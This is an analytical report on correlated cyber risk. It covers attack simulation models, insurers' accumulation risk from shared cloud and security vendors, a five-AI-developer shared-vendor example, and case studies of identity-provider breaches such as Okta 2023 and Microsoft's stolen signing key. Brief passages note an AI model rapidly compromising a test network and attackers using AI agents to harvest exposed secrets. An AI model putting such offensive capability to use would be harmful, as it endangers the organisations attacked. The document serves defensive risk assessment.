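A simulation that draws the time for each component separately can underestimate how many attacks are fast. Suppose an attacker must get through three components in a row, none with known flaws, and 10% of attackers are experts while the rest are novices. If the averages are treated as exact times, an expert needs 63 days and a novice 580. When the simulation picks one skill level for each run, 10% of attacks take 63 days. If it picks a new level for each component, only 0.1% do, because all three picks have to be expert. McQueen and colleagues avoid this error by calculating results for one skill level at a time.

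MAL gives each attack step a distribution of times, and that distribution may already average over attackers of different skill. Nyberg and colleagues note that the user can represent an attacker's sophistication by changing the library and the times. An analyst can run the simulation once for each kind of attacker and average the results, as with a Bayesian attack graph. Within each run, the simulation can still draw the times independently, because they now represent only luck and differences between the components.

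McQueen and colleagues also showed why a simulation must follow attack routes. They compared an industrial control system before and after security improvements that removed 86% of its known flaws. The most important attack route went through a component that had lost only 42% of its flaws, and the time to compromise that component rose by only 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill.

The weakest part of the model is its data. To estimate what share of flaws each type of attacker could exploit, McQueen and colleagues had one expert judge 20 flaws. They describe their choice of one working day for an attack with a ready exploit as somewhat arbitrary. Later researchers have looked for better sources of these times. *A Method for Assigning Probability Distributions in Attack Simulation Languages* (Xiong, Hacks and Lagerström, 2021) proposes a way to assign the distributions, and *Estimating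 Time-To-Compromise for Industrial Control System Attack Techniques Through Vulnerability Data* (Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, 2023) uses an equation based on known vulnerabilities.

Attack step times estimated from human attackers may now be much too long, given how quickly GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest test network. An AI model that speeds up one step will probably speed up most of the others. An analyst who updates the times should therefore shorten them together, in a separate set of simulation runs for attackers who have such a model.

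### Comparisons with experts

CySeMoL's developers tested whether its assessments were as good as those of security professionals. *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment*, a student thesis on P²CySeMoL, calls this method a Turing test because the judges rate assessments without knowing which came from the software. They found CySeMoL's assessments about as reasonable as a professional's, which is encouraging for a company that can't afford a specialist. But the judges relied on their own expertise, so the test could not detect mistakes that experts and the software share. If security professionals habitually underestimate dependence, a tool that does the same will seem reasonable to them.

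A later study by Katsikeas, Rencelj Ling and colleagues, *coreLang validation*, used more points of comparison, setting simulation results against expert assessments, data from penetration testing training, and random guesses. They expected the simulations to be at least as accurate as the experts on average, especially for complex systems, and found that they were more accurate on average. That makes coreLang a credible substitute for an expert's opinion about which attacks will work, and a cheaper one once someone has built the model.

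Many other tests check only that a library behaves as its writers intended. Katsikeas, Hacks and colleagues modeled the company networks in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and discussed the results with the same specialists who had helped design coreLang. The library based on MITRE ATT&CK has 79 tests, 35 of which combine several techniques from real attacks and security alerts. Such tests can find a missing attack step or a wrong connection, but they can't show whether a step modeled as taking 10 days does take that long, because a successful past attack is compatible with almost any distribution of times.

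To check an estimated joint failure probability, researchers would need to have many attackers target the same network and record how often several controls failed in the same attack. Nyberg and colleagues could have done something close to this, because their model represented a network that they could also run on virtual machines. They left the comparison for later work and remarked that there was little precedent for it. So the evidence supports using attack simulation to compare designs and find the quickest attack routes, but gives much less support to a figure such as 5.7% for the chance of a breach.

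### Trained attackers and cloud systems

Much of the new research in 2026 is about automated attackers and defenders that learn. Nyberg and colleagues made 30 variants of their network model, with about 800 attack steps each on average, and trained an attacker by rewarding it for reaching valuable data and penalizing unnecessary steps. It reached its targets more efficiently than standard search methods, even in variants it had not trained on. They also trained defenders to respond to alerts at the lowest cost. A simple set of hand-written rules did best when every alert was accurate, but one of the trained defenders did better than the rules when there were false and missed alerts.

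The trained defenders performed much worse against the trained attacker, which was not used in their training. The estimated benefit of a defense can therefore depend heavily on how the simulated attacker behaves, even when the network and the times stay the same. A company should test a proposed control against several kinds of attacker before relying on the result.

Attackers can also change the systems they are attacking. At Stryker, the intruder reportedly created a new administrator account, which no model of the company's accounts made before the attack would have included. Such changes are especially common in the cloud, where an attacker with the right permissions can create a machine or an account with a single command. *Modeling and Simulating Cyberattacks with Dynamic Graphs* (Engström, 2026) extends MAL so that simulated attackers can create and destroy objects during an attack.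 Engström tested the extension on three cloud penetration testing scenarios that involved such changes, and a combination of two search algorithms found nearly the best possible attack in each.

The cloud also makes it easier to build the model. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) identifies manual construction as the persistent weakness of these methods, because a hand-built model scales poorly and inherits the assumptions of the expert who built it. A cloud provider already has a record of its customers' machines, accounts and permissions, so it can generate much of the graph automatically. Google's Security Command Center simulates attacks on a customer's cloud and scores how exposed its most valuable resources are. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud searches for routes an attacker could take.

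An automatic model of this kind will normally include an account with access to many machines, a shared dependency that an analyst might forget to draw. It will miss an administrator password that also works on a system the provider can't see, such as a second cloud. Exposure scores are meant for deciding what to fix first. Like a severity score, one is not the probability of a breach, so a company can't multiply it by the failure probability of another control.

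## Accumulation risk from shared cloud and security vendors

A cloud provider can map one customer's systems automatically, but an insurer also needs to know which of its customers share a provider. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies and 300 of them use the same cloud, one failure at that provider could lead to 300 claims in a day. Insurers call the risk that one event causes losses at many organizations accumulation risk. The calculations resemble those for one company's layered controls, with companies in place of controls and the shared supplier as the common cause of failure.

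### How insurers estimate accumulated losses

The insurer starts by mapping which customers depend on which suppliers. As a shortcut, it can assume that its customers use each cloud provider in proportion to the provider's market share. *Cloud Down* (2018), a study by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the risk modeling company AIR Worldwide, compares this shortcut with a map of the providers that individual US businesses use. The two methods gave similar results for whole industries. For one hypothetical insurer, however, the average estimate of its customers' losses from a three-to-six-day outage was $1.1 billion using market shares and $850 million using the map. The shortcut would instead underestimate losses if most of the insurer's customers used the failed provider.

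Even a good record of which providers companies use can leave out which systems share a building. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, describe the 2021 fire at a data center of the French company OVHcloud. Some customers also lost their backups, which were stored in the building that burned.

Next, the insurer defines events, such as a four-day outage at one provider, and works out what each would cost every customer. Suppose a company loses $1 million for each day it cannot work, and half of its cloud-based work runs on the failed provider, so a full day of the outage costs it $500,000. After one day, a backup plan halves the loss. When the service returns after four days, the remaining loss shrinks steadily to zero over two days. In Lopez and Nkameni's model, this adds up to the equivalent of three full days of loss (1 + 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/2), or $1.5 million.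 Without the backup plan, the company would lose $2.5 million.

Isolated interruptions vary in length between customers, and the variation averages out across a large group. When a provider fails, all of its customers lose service for the same length of time. A simulation therefore has to draw the length of the outage once and apply it to every customer, just as an attack simulation draws a single time for a shared directory.

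The insurer also needs a yearly probability for each event, which is the weakest part of the estimate. Lopez and Nkameni consider this probability impossible to estimate accurately for provider-wide failures, so they calculate only how much an insurer would lose if one happened. Risk Management Solutions and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Managing Cyber Insurance Accumulation Risk* (2016) likewise presents its scenarios as stress tests, not forecasts. CyberCube, an analytics firm, and Munich Re, a reinsurer, surveyed 93 security experts for *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* to fill gaps where data are scarce or don't exist.

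Once each event has a probability, a computer simulates many thousands of years and adds up the losses in each. The insurer then looks at the worst years, called the tail. The 99.5% value at risk is the loss that only one year in 200 exceeds. The conditional tail expectation is the average loss in years at least that bad.

Lopez and Nkameni use such measures to advise insurers on how to spread their customers across providers. Their stress measure adds up the losses from an outage at each provider. If every provider's outage is equally damaging, this sum is the same whether the customers all use one provider or are spread evenly over ten. Spreading them helps only through a separate term, the variance of ordinary losses. An insurer worried about a single catastrophe should also look at the largest loss from any one provider, which would be a tenth as large with ten providers.

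### Five AI developers with one vendor

Suppose five AI developers each have a 5% chance per year that an attacker compromises them. If these compromises are independent, attackers compromise at least one developer in 22.6% of years (1 − 0.95⁵) and all five in about 3 of every 10 million years (0.05⁵).

Now suppose that all five developers use the same vendor, and that in 1% of years an attacker compromises the vendor and gets into every developer through it. To keep each developer's total annual chance of compromise at 5%, its chance of being compromised in other ways must be 4.04%, because 1 − 0.99 × 0.9596 ≈ 5%.

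| Developers that fall in a year | Independent | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.6% |
| One | 20.4% | 17.0% |
| Two | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Three or four | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 1.0% |
| Average number | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 99.5% value at risk | 2 | 5 |

The average is the same in both columns because averages add up whether or not the events are independent. But the shared vendor makes it about 32,000 times as likely that all five developers are compromised in the same year. As with correlated entry points, it also lowers the chance that at least one is compromised, from 22.6% to 19.4%.

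The relevant figure depends on the harm. If one stolen model is enough to cause a disaster, the shared vendor makes the disaster slightly less likely. An insurer that covers all five developers, or a government that relies on at least one of them staying secure, should worry much more about the 1%.

This comparison assumes that each developer's total risk stays at 5%. If the vendor instead adds its 1% to the existing 5%, at least one developer falls in 23.4% of years, so sharing the vendor raises both the chance that at least one falls and the chance that all five do. A vendor with better security than the developers could provide themselves might lower each developer's risk and the chance that at least one falls, while still raising the chance that all five do.

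### Common shocks and copulas

The example is a common-shock model, in which some events strike one company and others strike several at once. It applies the beta factor idea to companies, with a β of 20%. Zeller and Scherer (2024), in *Is accumulation risk in cyber methodically underestimated?*, give the general form:

a company's incident rate = rate of its own incidents + sum of the rates of shared events that affect it

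Every group of companies could have its own rate of shared events, so a model of ten companies would need 1,023 rates. Zeller and Scherer reduce this to ten by assuming that the rate depends only on how many companies an event affects. In their example, an average of one event a year affects a single company, one affects two companies, and so on up to ten. Together these events cause an average of 55 incidents a year.

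Suppose an insurer records every incident but not which ones had the same cause. Its average and the price of each company's policy are still correct. But it will estimate that only one year in 200 has more than 76 incidents, when the correct figure is 113. If it links each incident to its shared event half the time, its estimate rises only to 90. The insurer could not detect the mistake from its average profits, and might not notice it until a very bad year.

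Some shared causes are easy to recognize. In early 2021, attackers used four previously unknown flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server against an estimated 60,000 organizations, and the publicity helped insurers connect the claims. According to Zeller and Scherer, a flaw in the Windows printing service is harder to trace because the intruder may use it only to reach another system and cause the damage months later. The details may be in an email or a forensic report that nobody enters into the claims database.

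A copula is a function that combines the developers' separate probability distributions into a joint distribution without changing any of them. It adds dependence without specifying the cause. The Gaussian copula, for example, assigns each developer a score from a bell curve and counts the developer as compromised if the score falls in the worst 5% of the curve. The analyst chooses how strongly the scores are correlated.

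With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, any two developers are both compromised in 1.2% of years, almost the same as with the shared vendor. But all five are compromised together in only 0.16% of years, compared with 1% with the shared vendor. An analyst who fitted this copula to data on pairs would therefore underestimate the probability of this worst case by a factor of about six. Other copulas, such as the t-copula, make extreme scores coincide more often, but choosing between them would require far more records of joint failures than exist.

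*Modeling and pricing cyber insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2023) calls copulas a top-down approach and common factors a bottom-up one. Common factors are usually the better choice for modeling a few AI developers, because an analyst can ask which vendors the developers share but has no good way to guess the correlation between the bell-curve scores in a Gaussian copula.

For malware that spreads between companies, Awiszus and colleagues recommend a different kind of model, in which each infection raises the chance of others. Such models can still contain a hidden independence assumption. In *A novel k-generation propagation model for cyber risk*, Ren and Zhang (2024) calculate the chance that an attack spreads down several levels of a network by multiplying the chances that it is strong enough for each level. But each attack in their model has a single initial strength, which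 shrinks by a fixed proportion at each level, so an attack that can pass the hardest level can pass all the others. If half of attacks are strong enough for one level, 40% for another and 20% for a third, multiplying gives 4%, but the correct answer is 20%.

### Losses from outages

Most published estimates concern outages, in which customers cannot use a service. Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide modeled how the failure of one large cloud provider would affect 12.4 million US businesses. Their figures cover business lost during the interruption, whatever caused the outage.

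| Event | Total loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario: a top-three US cloud down for 3–6 days | $6.9–14.7 billion | $1.5–2.8 billion |
| Scenario: the 10th- to 15th-largest down for 3–6 days | $1.1–2.1 billion | $0.22–0.45 billion |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | over $5 billion in the US | much lower |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | no estimate | $38–581 million |

The scenario figures are central estimates. Insurance Journal (2018) gives a range of $5.3 billion to $19 billion for a top-three provider. Insurers would pay only about a fifth of the total because many businesses had no cyber insurance or low limits, so insured losses understate the total harm.

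According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers by sending them an update with 21 input fields instead of the expected 20. CrowdStrike sells security software, so the dependency they shared was itself a control.

The Amazon outage on October 20, 2025 began when two automated systems tried to update the same data at once. It lasted up to 12 hours and affected more than 70,000 organizations. CyberCube produced the wide range in the table, and Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) put the likely figure near the bottom, at about $40 million. Many policies start paying for a supplier's outage only after eight hours or more, so a short outage can be very disruptive but cost insurers little. Nine days later, a mistaken configuration change disrupted Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's controls for catching such mistakes failed because of a software bug.

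A cluster of outages does not prove a common cause. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, failures disrupted Microsoft 365, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. Officials and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them, as Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on urgent patching after the discovery of flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites.

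Outages can be dependent even when no single event links them. A rush to patch could make failures more likely at many organizations at once, even though each organization makes its own mistake. Awiszus and colleagues describe Cox processes, which model this kind of dependence by letting a shared condition raise or lower every organization's incident rate. Suppose ten organizations each have an outage in 2% of normal weeks and 20% of patching weeks, and one week in 20 is a patching week. At least five of them then have outages in the same week about once in 12 years. An analyst who used only the average rate of 2.9% and assumed independence would expect this about once in 4,200 years. Nobody has shown that patching explains most of the November outages, but "no evidence of a link" does not rule out a shared condition.

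### From outage to compromise

For an AI developer worried about theft, a compromised vendor is more dangerous than one that stops working. Customers notice an outage at once, and most can resume work when it ends. An intruder who gets into customers' systems through a vendor may stay hidden for months, and restoring service does not recover stolen model weights. Outage records therefore cannot be used to estimate the 1% in the five-developer example.

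The Exchange attacks and the 2017 malware outbreaks WannaCry and NotPetya are better guides to how a compromise spreads through a shared product. Munich Re's *Dealing with cyber accumulation risk* says that attacks of that period infected organizations in 65 countries and sometimes caused losses in the billions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports, in a review of earlier research, that NotPetya also affected companies through their suppliers and that cyber losses have heavy tails, meaning a few extreme events account for much of the total.

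Lloyd's has estimated global losses of $15 billion to $121 billion from an extreme cloud outage and $3.5 trillion from a malicious attack that it expects about once in 30 years, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. The scenarios differ in many ways besides malice, so the gap does not measure how much worse a compromise is than an outage. But it suggests that a record of modest outage losses is weak evidence that losses from attacks would also be modest.

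A vendor compromise also may not reach every customer. Suppose an attacker compromises the shared vendor in 2% of years instead of 1%, but then has an independent 50% chance of getting into each developer through it. The vendor still contributes 1 percentage point to each developer's 5% annual risk. At least one developer is now compromised in 20.2% of years, and all five in 0.08%, about a thirteenth of the earlier figure. To calculate the chance that all five are compromised, analysts need to know how far one vendor compromise would spread, as well as how much the vendor adds to each developer's risk. The spread depends on the access each developer gives the vendor.

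*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) simulates such an event with an AI vendor that many banks use. A few vendors serve most of the simulated banks, so one vendor's problem becomes a problem for the banking system. The worst losses also grow at an increasing rate as patching takes longer. Because the banking system is simulated, the results are better evidence of what makes such an event worse than of how often one would happen.

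### The economics of shared software

Correlation between companies' losses makes insurance more expensive even when expected losses stay the same. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies that each have a 5% yearly chance of losing $1 million. Its expected losses are $5 million a year. If the companies' losses are independent, $11 million is enough to cover all but the worst year in 200. If 1 percentage point of each company's 5% risk comes from a shared vendor whose failure would hit all 100 companies at once, the insurer needs $100 million to meet the same standard. If holding the money beyond expected losses costs the insurer 10% a year, the premium needed to cover its costs rises from $56,000 per company to $145,000, nearly three times the expected loss.

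Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguish correlated failures across companies from those inside a single company. Correlation inside a company makes its losses less predictable and gives it more reason to buy insurance, while correlation across companies leads insurers to charge more. A dishonest employee may damage many systems at one company without affecting any other, so insurers can cover that risk fairly cheaply. A worm that exploits Windows can hit everyone, which makes it hard to insure even though it is the kind of risk companies most want covered. Böhme and Kataria also made rough estimates of correlation from attacks on networks of decoy computers.

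A company can reduce the correlation between failures of its own systems by running different software on them. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, model a company that can split its computers between two products. Suppose each product suffers one successful attack a year that disables every computer running it, and a fifth of those attacks exploit a flaw that both products have. A company that uses one product loses all its computers once a year. Splitting them equally leaves the average annual loss unchanged, but the company loses half its computers 1.6 times a year and all of them only once in five years.

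Chen and colleagues prove that any company that dislikes risk should prefer a mixture of two products to a single product if attacks on the two are about equally common. If one product is attacked much less often, using it everywhere may be better. Having more flaws in common makes failures more correlated and reduces the benefit of mixing.

Companies have less reason to avoid a vendor that other companies use, because the benefit goes mostly to insurers and the public. In the five-developer example, a developer that moves to an equally secure vendor of its own cuts the chance that all five fall from 1% to 0.05%, but its own chance of falling stays at 5%. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on financial firms' use of AI, makes the related point that individual firms cannot see a shared dependency or remove it with their own controls. An insurer or regulator that collects supplier lists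 from all of them can at least see it.

### What is public about AI developers' suppliers

Nobody appears to have published a map of the vendors that the leading AI developers share. *The AI Resilience Gap* observes that a small number of firms supply the most capable models and that the infrastructure behind those firms is even more concentrated, but it does not name the suppliers. Some overlap is public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models and run the largest clouds, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced computing contracts with both Amazon and Microsoft.

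Even if two developers use the same cloud provider, one intruder may not be able to reach both developers' weights. The developers may keep them in different regions or under separate encryption keys, and a cloud customer normally can't access another customer's account. The vendors that matter most may be much less visible than the cloud providers. They could include the makers of endpoint agents, login systems and server management software, and developers have good reason to hide from attackers which ones they use.

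Insurers face a similar problem with companies that build on the same AI model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss, but cannot easily price correlated losses from a failure at an AI provider. Unlike a hurricane, a flaw in a widely used model has no physical location and no agreed scale for its severity.

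Without supplier lists, the 1 percentage point in the five-developer example is an assumption. If a compromise of the vendor breaches every developer, the chance that all five are breached is almost exactly the number the analyst chooses, so 0.1 points gives 0.1% and 2.5 points gives 2.5%. Developers could improve this estimate by confidentially giving an insurer or a government agency their supplier lists and a record of what each supplier can access.

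## Identity providers as a shared point of failure

The identity provider is likely to stand out on a list of suppliers and what each can access, because so many other controls accept its logins. With single sign-on, an employee logs in once and can then open email, shared files and the server management console. The identity provider checks the employee's password, usually a second factor such as a code or a hardware key, and perhaps whether the company manages the laptop. It then issues a token, a short digital record of who the user is and when the permission expires, and signs it with a secret key. Each application checks the signature with the matching public key and, if it is valid, lets the user in without repeating the other checks.

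*Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Smith, 2021), testimony to the US Senate by Microsoft's president, compares these tokens to electronic key cards, since a valid card opens a door no matter who carries it. An application likewise can't tell a user who completed a full login from an intruder with a stolen or forged token. Every application that trusts the same provider has this weakness, so their login checks can all fail at once.

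Single sign-on may still be the right choice, because employees have fewer passwords to reuse or lose and the company can revoke a departing employee's access in one place. It lowers the marginal failure probability of each application's login but makes the logins much more likely to fail together.

### Which controls trust the identity provider

| Control | What it usually takes from the identity provider |
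|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | The provider checks the second factor and can enroll a new one |
| Device check | The provider often keeps the list of approved devices |
| Administrator console | Accepts the provider's tokens |
| Approval tool | Recognizes approvers by their accounts |
| Access to logs | Staff log in through the provider, which also records the logins |
| Hardware key held offline | Nothing, if the protected system checks the key itself |
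| Physical limit on outgoing data | Nothing, if nobody can change it remotely |

The conditions in the last two rows matter. If an employee uses a hardware key to log in to the identity provider, the provider checks the key once and then starts a session, which a thief can use without the key. A slow cable out of a server room limits outgoing data even if an intruder controls every account in the company, but that intruder could remove a limit that administrators set through a console.

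The number of these controls an intruder can defeat depends on what the intruder has compromised. A stolen session gives the intruder one user's access until the session expires. With an administrator account, the intruder can create users and change login rules throughout one company. The provider's support staff may have access to several customers, so a compromise of their access may extend to those customers too. A signing key lets its holder make tokens for any user of the applications that trust the key. A flaw in the provider may expose every customer.

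### One session or one administrator

Attackers steal sessions in bulk. *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers used stolen tokens and registered 48 of their own devices in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider. A device check that accepts any registered device would admit these too. In a separate campaign, attackers deceived employees with messages about passkeys, a replacement for passwords. Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues (2026), in *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise*, found that the attackers gave themselves lasting multi-factor access and reached email and shared files. In both campaigns, attackers who got past the first control also took over one that should have been a second layer.

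An administrator's account is much more useful to an attacker. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2023), the attackers who targeted the casino companies MGM and Caesars in 2023 talked staff into resetting the multi-factor login of administrators at Okta, the companies' identity provider. The attack on Stryker reportedly also went through an administrator account.

Applications also have accounts, and no person is there to enter a second factor when an application logs in. The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that attackers using application accounts deleted most of the cloud storage accounts they targeted, in an intrusion that lasted 18 hours. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose AI agents searched the code-sharing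 site GitHub for application secrets and then acted inside the organizations those secrets gave them access to.

An attacker who controls one company's account can also use it to reach other companies. In November 2026, *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients* (Jones, 2026) reported a campaign that used valid credentials to reach the clients of managed service providers, which run other companies' IT. The same month, Okta linked an active group of phone scammers to a new site for publishing stolen data, though *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that nobody has confirmed who runs the site.

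### The provider's support staff

In 2023, an intruder got into the customer support system of Okta, which had more than 18,000 customers. According to the company's account, the intruder had access from September 28 to October 17 and opened files belonging to 134 customers (Bradbury, 2023, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*). Some files contained session tokens, which the intruder used to take over sessions at five customers. Okta's main login service was separate from the support system and continued to run normally (Bradbury, October 2023, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*).

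Customers noticed the intrusion before Okta did. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, an employee at the password manager company 1Password received an unexpected email about a report on administrators that the employee had supposedly requested. Canahuati (2023), in *Okta Support System incident and 1Password*, says the company ended the intruder's activity the same day, September 29, and found no compromise of user data or other sensitive systems. Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. It missed the intruder's downloads for 14 days of its investigation because opening a file from a different page of the support system produced a different kind of log entry.

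BeyondTrust (2023), a security company, published the most detailed account of which layers worked. The intruder had an administrator's session, so the hardware key that protected the administrator's login did not help. A rule that only company-managed devices could open the administrator console kept the intruder out of the console. But the rule did not cover commands that software sends directly to Okta, and the intruder used one to create a fake application account named to resemble BeyondTrust's real ones. BeyondTrust's monitoring raised an alert, and its staff disabled the account before anyone used it. They warned Okta that day, October 2, and Okta confirmed the breach 17 days later.

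The network services company Cloudflare discovered on October 18 that the intruder had compromised two employee accounts. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reports that this was more than 24 hours before Okta notified Cloudflare, and that Cloudflare contained the intrusion before it reached customer data or the production network.

Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials that the breach might have exposed, but missed four that it wrongly believed were unused. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, reports that in mid-November an attacker, probably working for a government, used those four to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database, and a week later into its source code. Cloudflare treated 76 of its 11,904 code repositories as stolen. Many of the 76 concerned identity, remote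 access and network management.

The attacker failed to log in to Cloudflare's Okta account or its customer dashboard, or to reach a server in a new data center. One of the four credentials opened a cloud environment, but Cloudflare had separated it from its global network and customer data. Prince and colleagues credit the access rules, firewalls and hardware keys that Cloudflare's own tools enforced with limiting the attack. About eight days after first gaining access, the attacker added an account to an administrator group, and an automated alert revealed the intrusion two minutes later. An attacker who took less noticeable steps might have stayed longer.

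A company that models a breach at its identity provider should account for the risk that remains after the provider shuts the intruder out. Okta did this in October, but the stolen credentials still worked at Cloudflare in November.

### Signing keys

Organizations can run their own login servers, each with its own signing key. In 2020, attackers whom the US government identified as Russian foreign intelligence got into many organizations through an update to SolarWinds' network management software and by other routes. In some of these organizations, they used administrator privileges to take over the signing key and forge login tokens. Each key worked only for its own organization, but anyone who had it could sign in as any employee to any service that trusted the tokens. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020) lists email, file storage, travel and timecard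 systems among the services that commonly trust such tokens.

Smith testified that the attackers forged tokens for 15% of the victims Microsoft had identified, which implies about nine of the 60 customers it had notified. In the remaining cases, they obtained credentials in other ways. The attackers could forge tokens only after taking over much of the victim's network, so an analyst should treat the theft of an organization's own key as a possible next step after the compromise of an administrator, not as an independent event.

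Forged tokens are hard to detect because the accounts and signatures are genuine. CISA advises defenders to look for actions outside a user's normal duties, such as someone in human resources opening a database of cyber threats. FireEye, a security company, uncovered the campaign when it investigated a breach of its own systems and asked Microsoft for help.

A cloud provider's own key, if stolen, can expose many of its customers at once. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examined how a group linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Combined with a separate flaw in Microsoft's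 systems, the key gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. It could also have opened other applications. Microsoft believes the group chose to limit the attack, perhaps to avoid detection.

Several controls should have prevented this. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, and stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. No alert warned staff that an old key was still active. The business email software should have rejected consumer keys but accepted them, and Microsoft had no working check for tokens it hadn't issued. The Board concluded that replacing the key on time would have made it useless by 2023, and that fixing the software would have protected the business accounts.

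These layers are nominally separate, but the Board attributed their failure to a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority. That makes the culture a common cause in the same sense as a shared administrator or a careless maintenance crew. The Board also found that other large cloud providers already had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack.

The State Department discovered the intrusion with an alert rule its own staff had written. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft sold only with a more expensive license. Few if any of the other victims had bought it, and most learned of the intrusion from Microsoft or the government. Their monitoring failed together because they lacked the same log. Microsoft canceled the key on June 24, eight days after the State Department's report, and the attackers soon turned to phishing, a sign that they had lost their access.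 When the Board finished its review nine months later, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group obtained the key but still didn't know the answer.

### A flaw in the provider itself

In July 2025 a security researcher found a way to act as any user, including any global administrator, at almost any organization that uses Entra ID. The exceptions were probably organizations on the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments. According to *One Token to rule them all*, the researcher's account, an attacker could have taken over an organization's email, files and cloud servers. The organization's access policies did not apply to the kind of token the attack used, so stricter settings would not have protected any customer.

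An attacker could have read a customer's user list, security policies or device records without leaving a trace. Most changes would have appeared in the logs, but attributed to a real administrator. Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide three days after it was reported and found no sign in its own records that anyone had abused it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the US-funded vulnerability catalog, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

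No known attack used this flaw, so the case is evidence of how far such a flaw would reach, but not of how often attackers exploit one. It is the clearest example of a shared cause that customers can't remove by improving their own controls, because the flaw would have exposed companies all at once, whatever their access policies.

### Which layers fell and which held

| Depth and case | Layers that fell | Layers that held | How it came to light |
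|---|---|---|---|
| One session: BeyondTrust, 2023 | Hardware-key login, restrictions on direct commands | Managed-device rule for the console, monitoring | The company's own alerts |
| One administrator: Stryker, 2026 | Device management and the devices under it | Services on two other companies' clouds | Devices were wiped |
| Support staff: Okta, 2023 | Support system, sessions at five customers | Main login service | Reports from customers |
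| Leftover credentials from Okta: Cloudflare, 2023 | Wiki, bug database, source code | Production network, customer data | Automated alert after about eight days |
| One organization's signing key: SolarWinds victims, 2020 | Login and multi-factor checks for many services | Few victims have published this | FireEye's investigation of its own breach |
| Provider's signing key: Microsoft, 2023 | Login, separation of consumer and business accounts, Microsoft's monitoring | The State Department's own alert rule | The State Department |
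| Flaw in the provider: Entra ID, 2025 (no known attack) | Login, access policies, logs of reading | Logs of most changes | An outside researcher |

Hardware keys appear to have failed at BeyondTrust but worked at Cloudflare, probably because different systems checked them. BeyondTrust's key protected the Okta login, which the intruder bypassed by stealing a session that was already logged in. Cloudflare's own tools also required a key for access to its internal systems, so an Okta session was not enough. A team that lists "hardware keys" as a layer without recording which system checks them could badly misjudge the dependence between the keys and the identity provider.

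In every case where the provider was compromised, someone outside the provider noticed first. An analyst should therefore be slow to count the provider's monitoring as a reliable layer. Customers' own alerts worked at BeyondTrust, Cloudflare and the State Department, although the State Department's depended on a log from the provider.

### What the cases imply about conditional probabilities

A control that checks only the token will fail close to 100% of the time when an attacker has a valid stolen or forged token. This follows from how single sign-on works, and the cases are consistent with it. The 90% failure rate in the earlier example of three controls that share an identity provider is reasonable for such controls. It would be too high for a control that adds its own check, such as BeyondTrust's managed-device rule, but there are too few cases to estimate by how much.

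The three Okta customers that published accounts all report that the intruder reached no customer data in the original breach. If three independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success could be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Two other customers had sessions taken over and have published nothing. If the intruder succeeded at both, the success rate among the five would be 40%. The rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Cloudflare's customers lost nothing, but its source code was probably stolen a month later with credentials from the same breach. For a company whose most valuable asset is its code, that theft would mean the layered controls had failed.

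A single probability for "the provider is compromised" also hides differences in depth, and depth is itself a common cause. Suppose that 90% of compromises involve one session, in which case each of three controls fails 20% of the time, independently. The other 10% involve a signing key, and each control then fails 95% of the time. (These percentages are only for illustration.) Each control fails in 27.5% of all compromises. Multiplying that figure by itself gives a 2.1% chance that all three fail, but the correct chance is 9.3%:

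0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 0.95³ = 0.093

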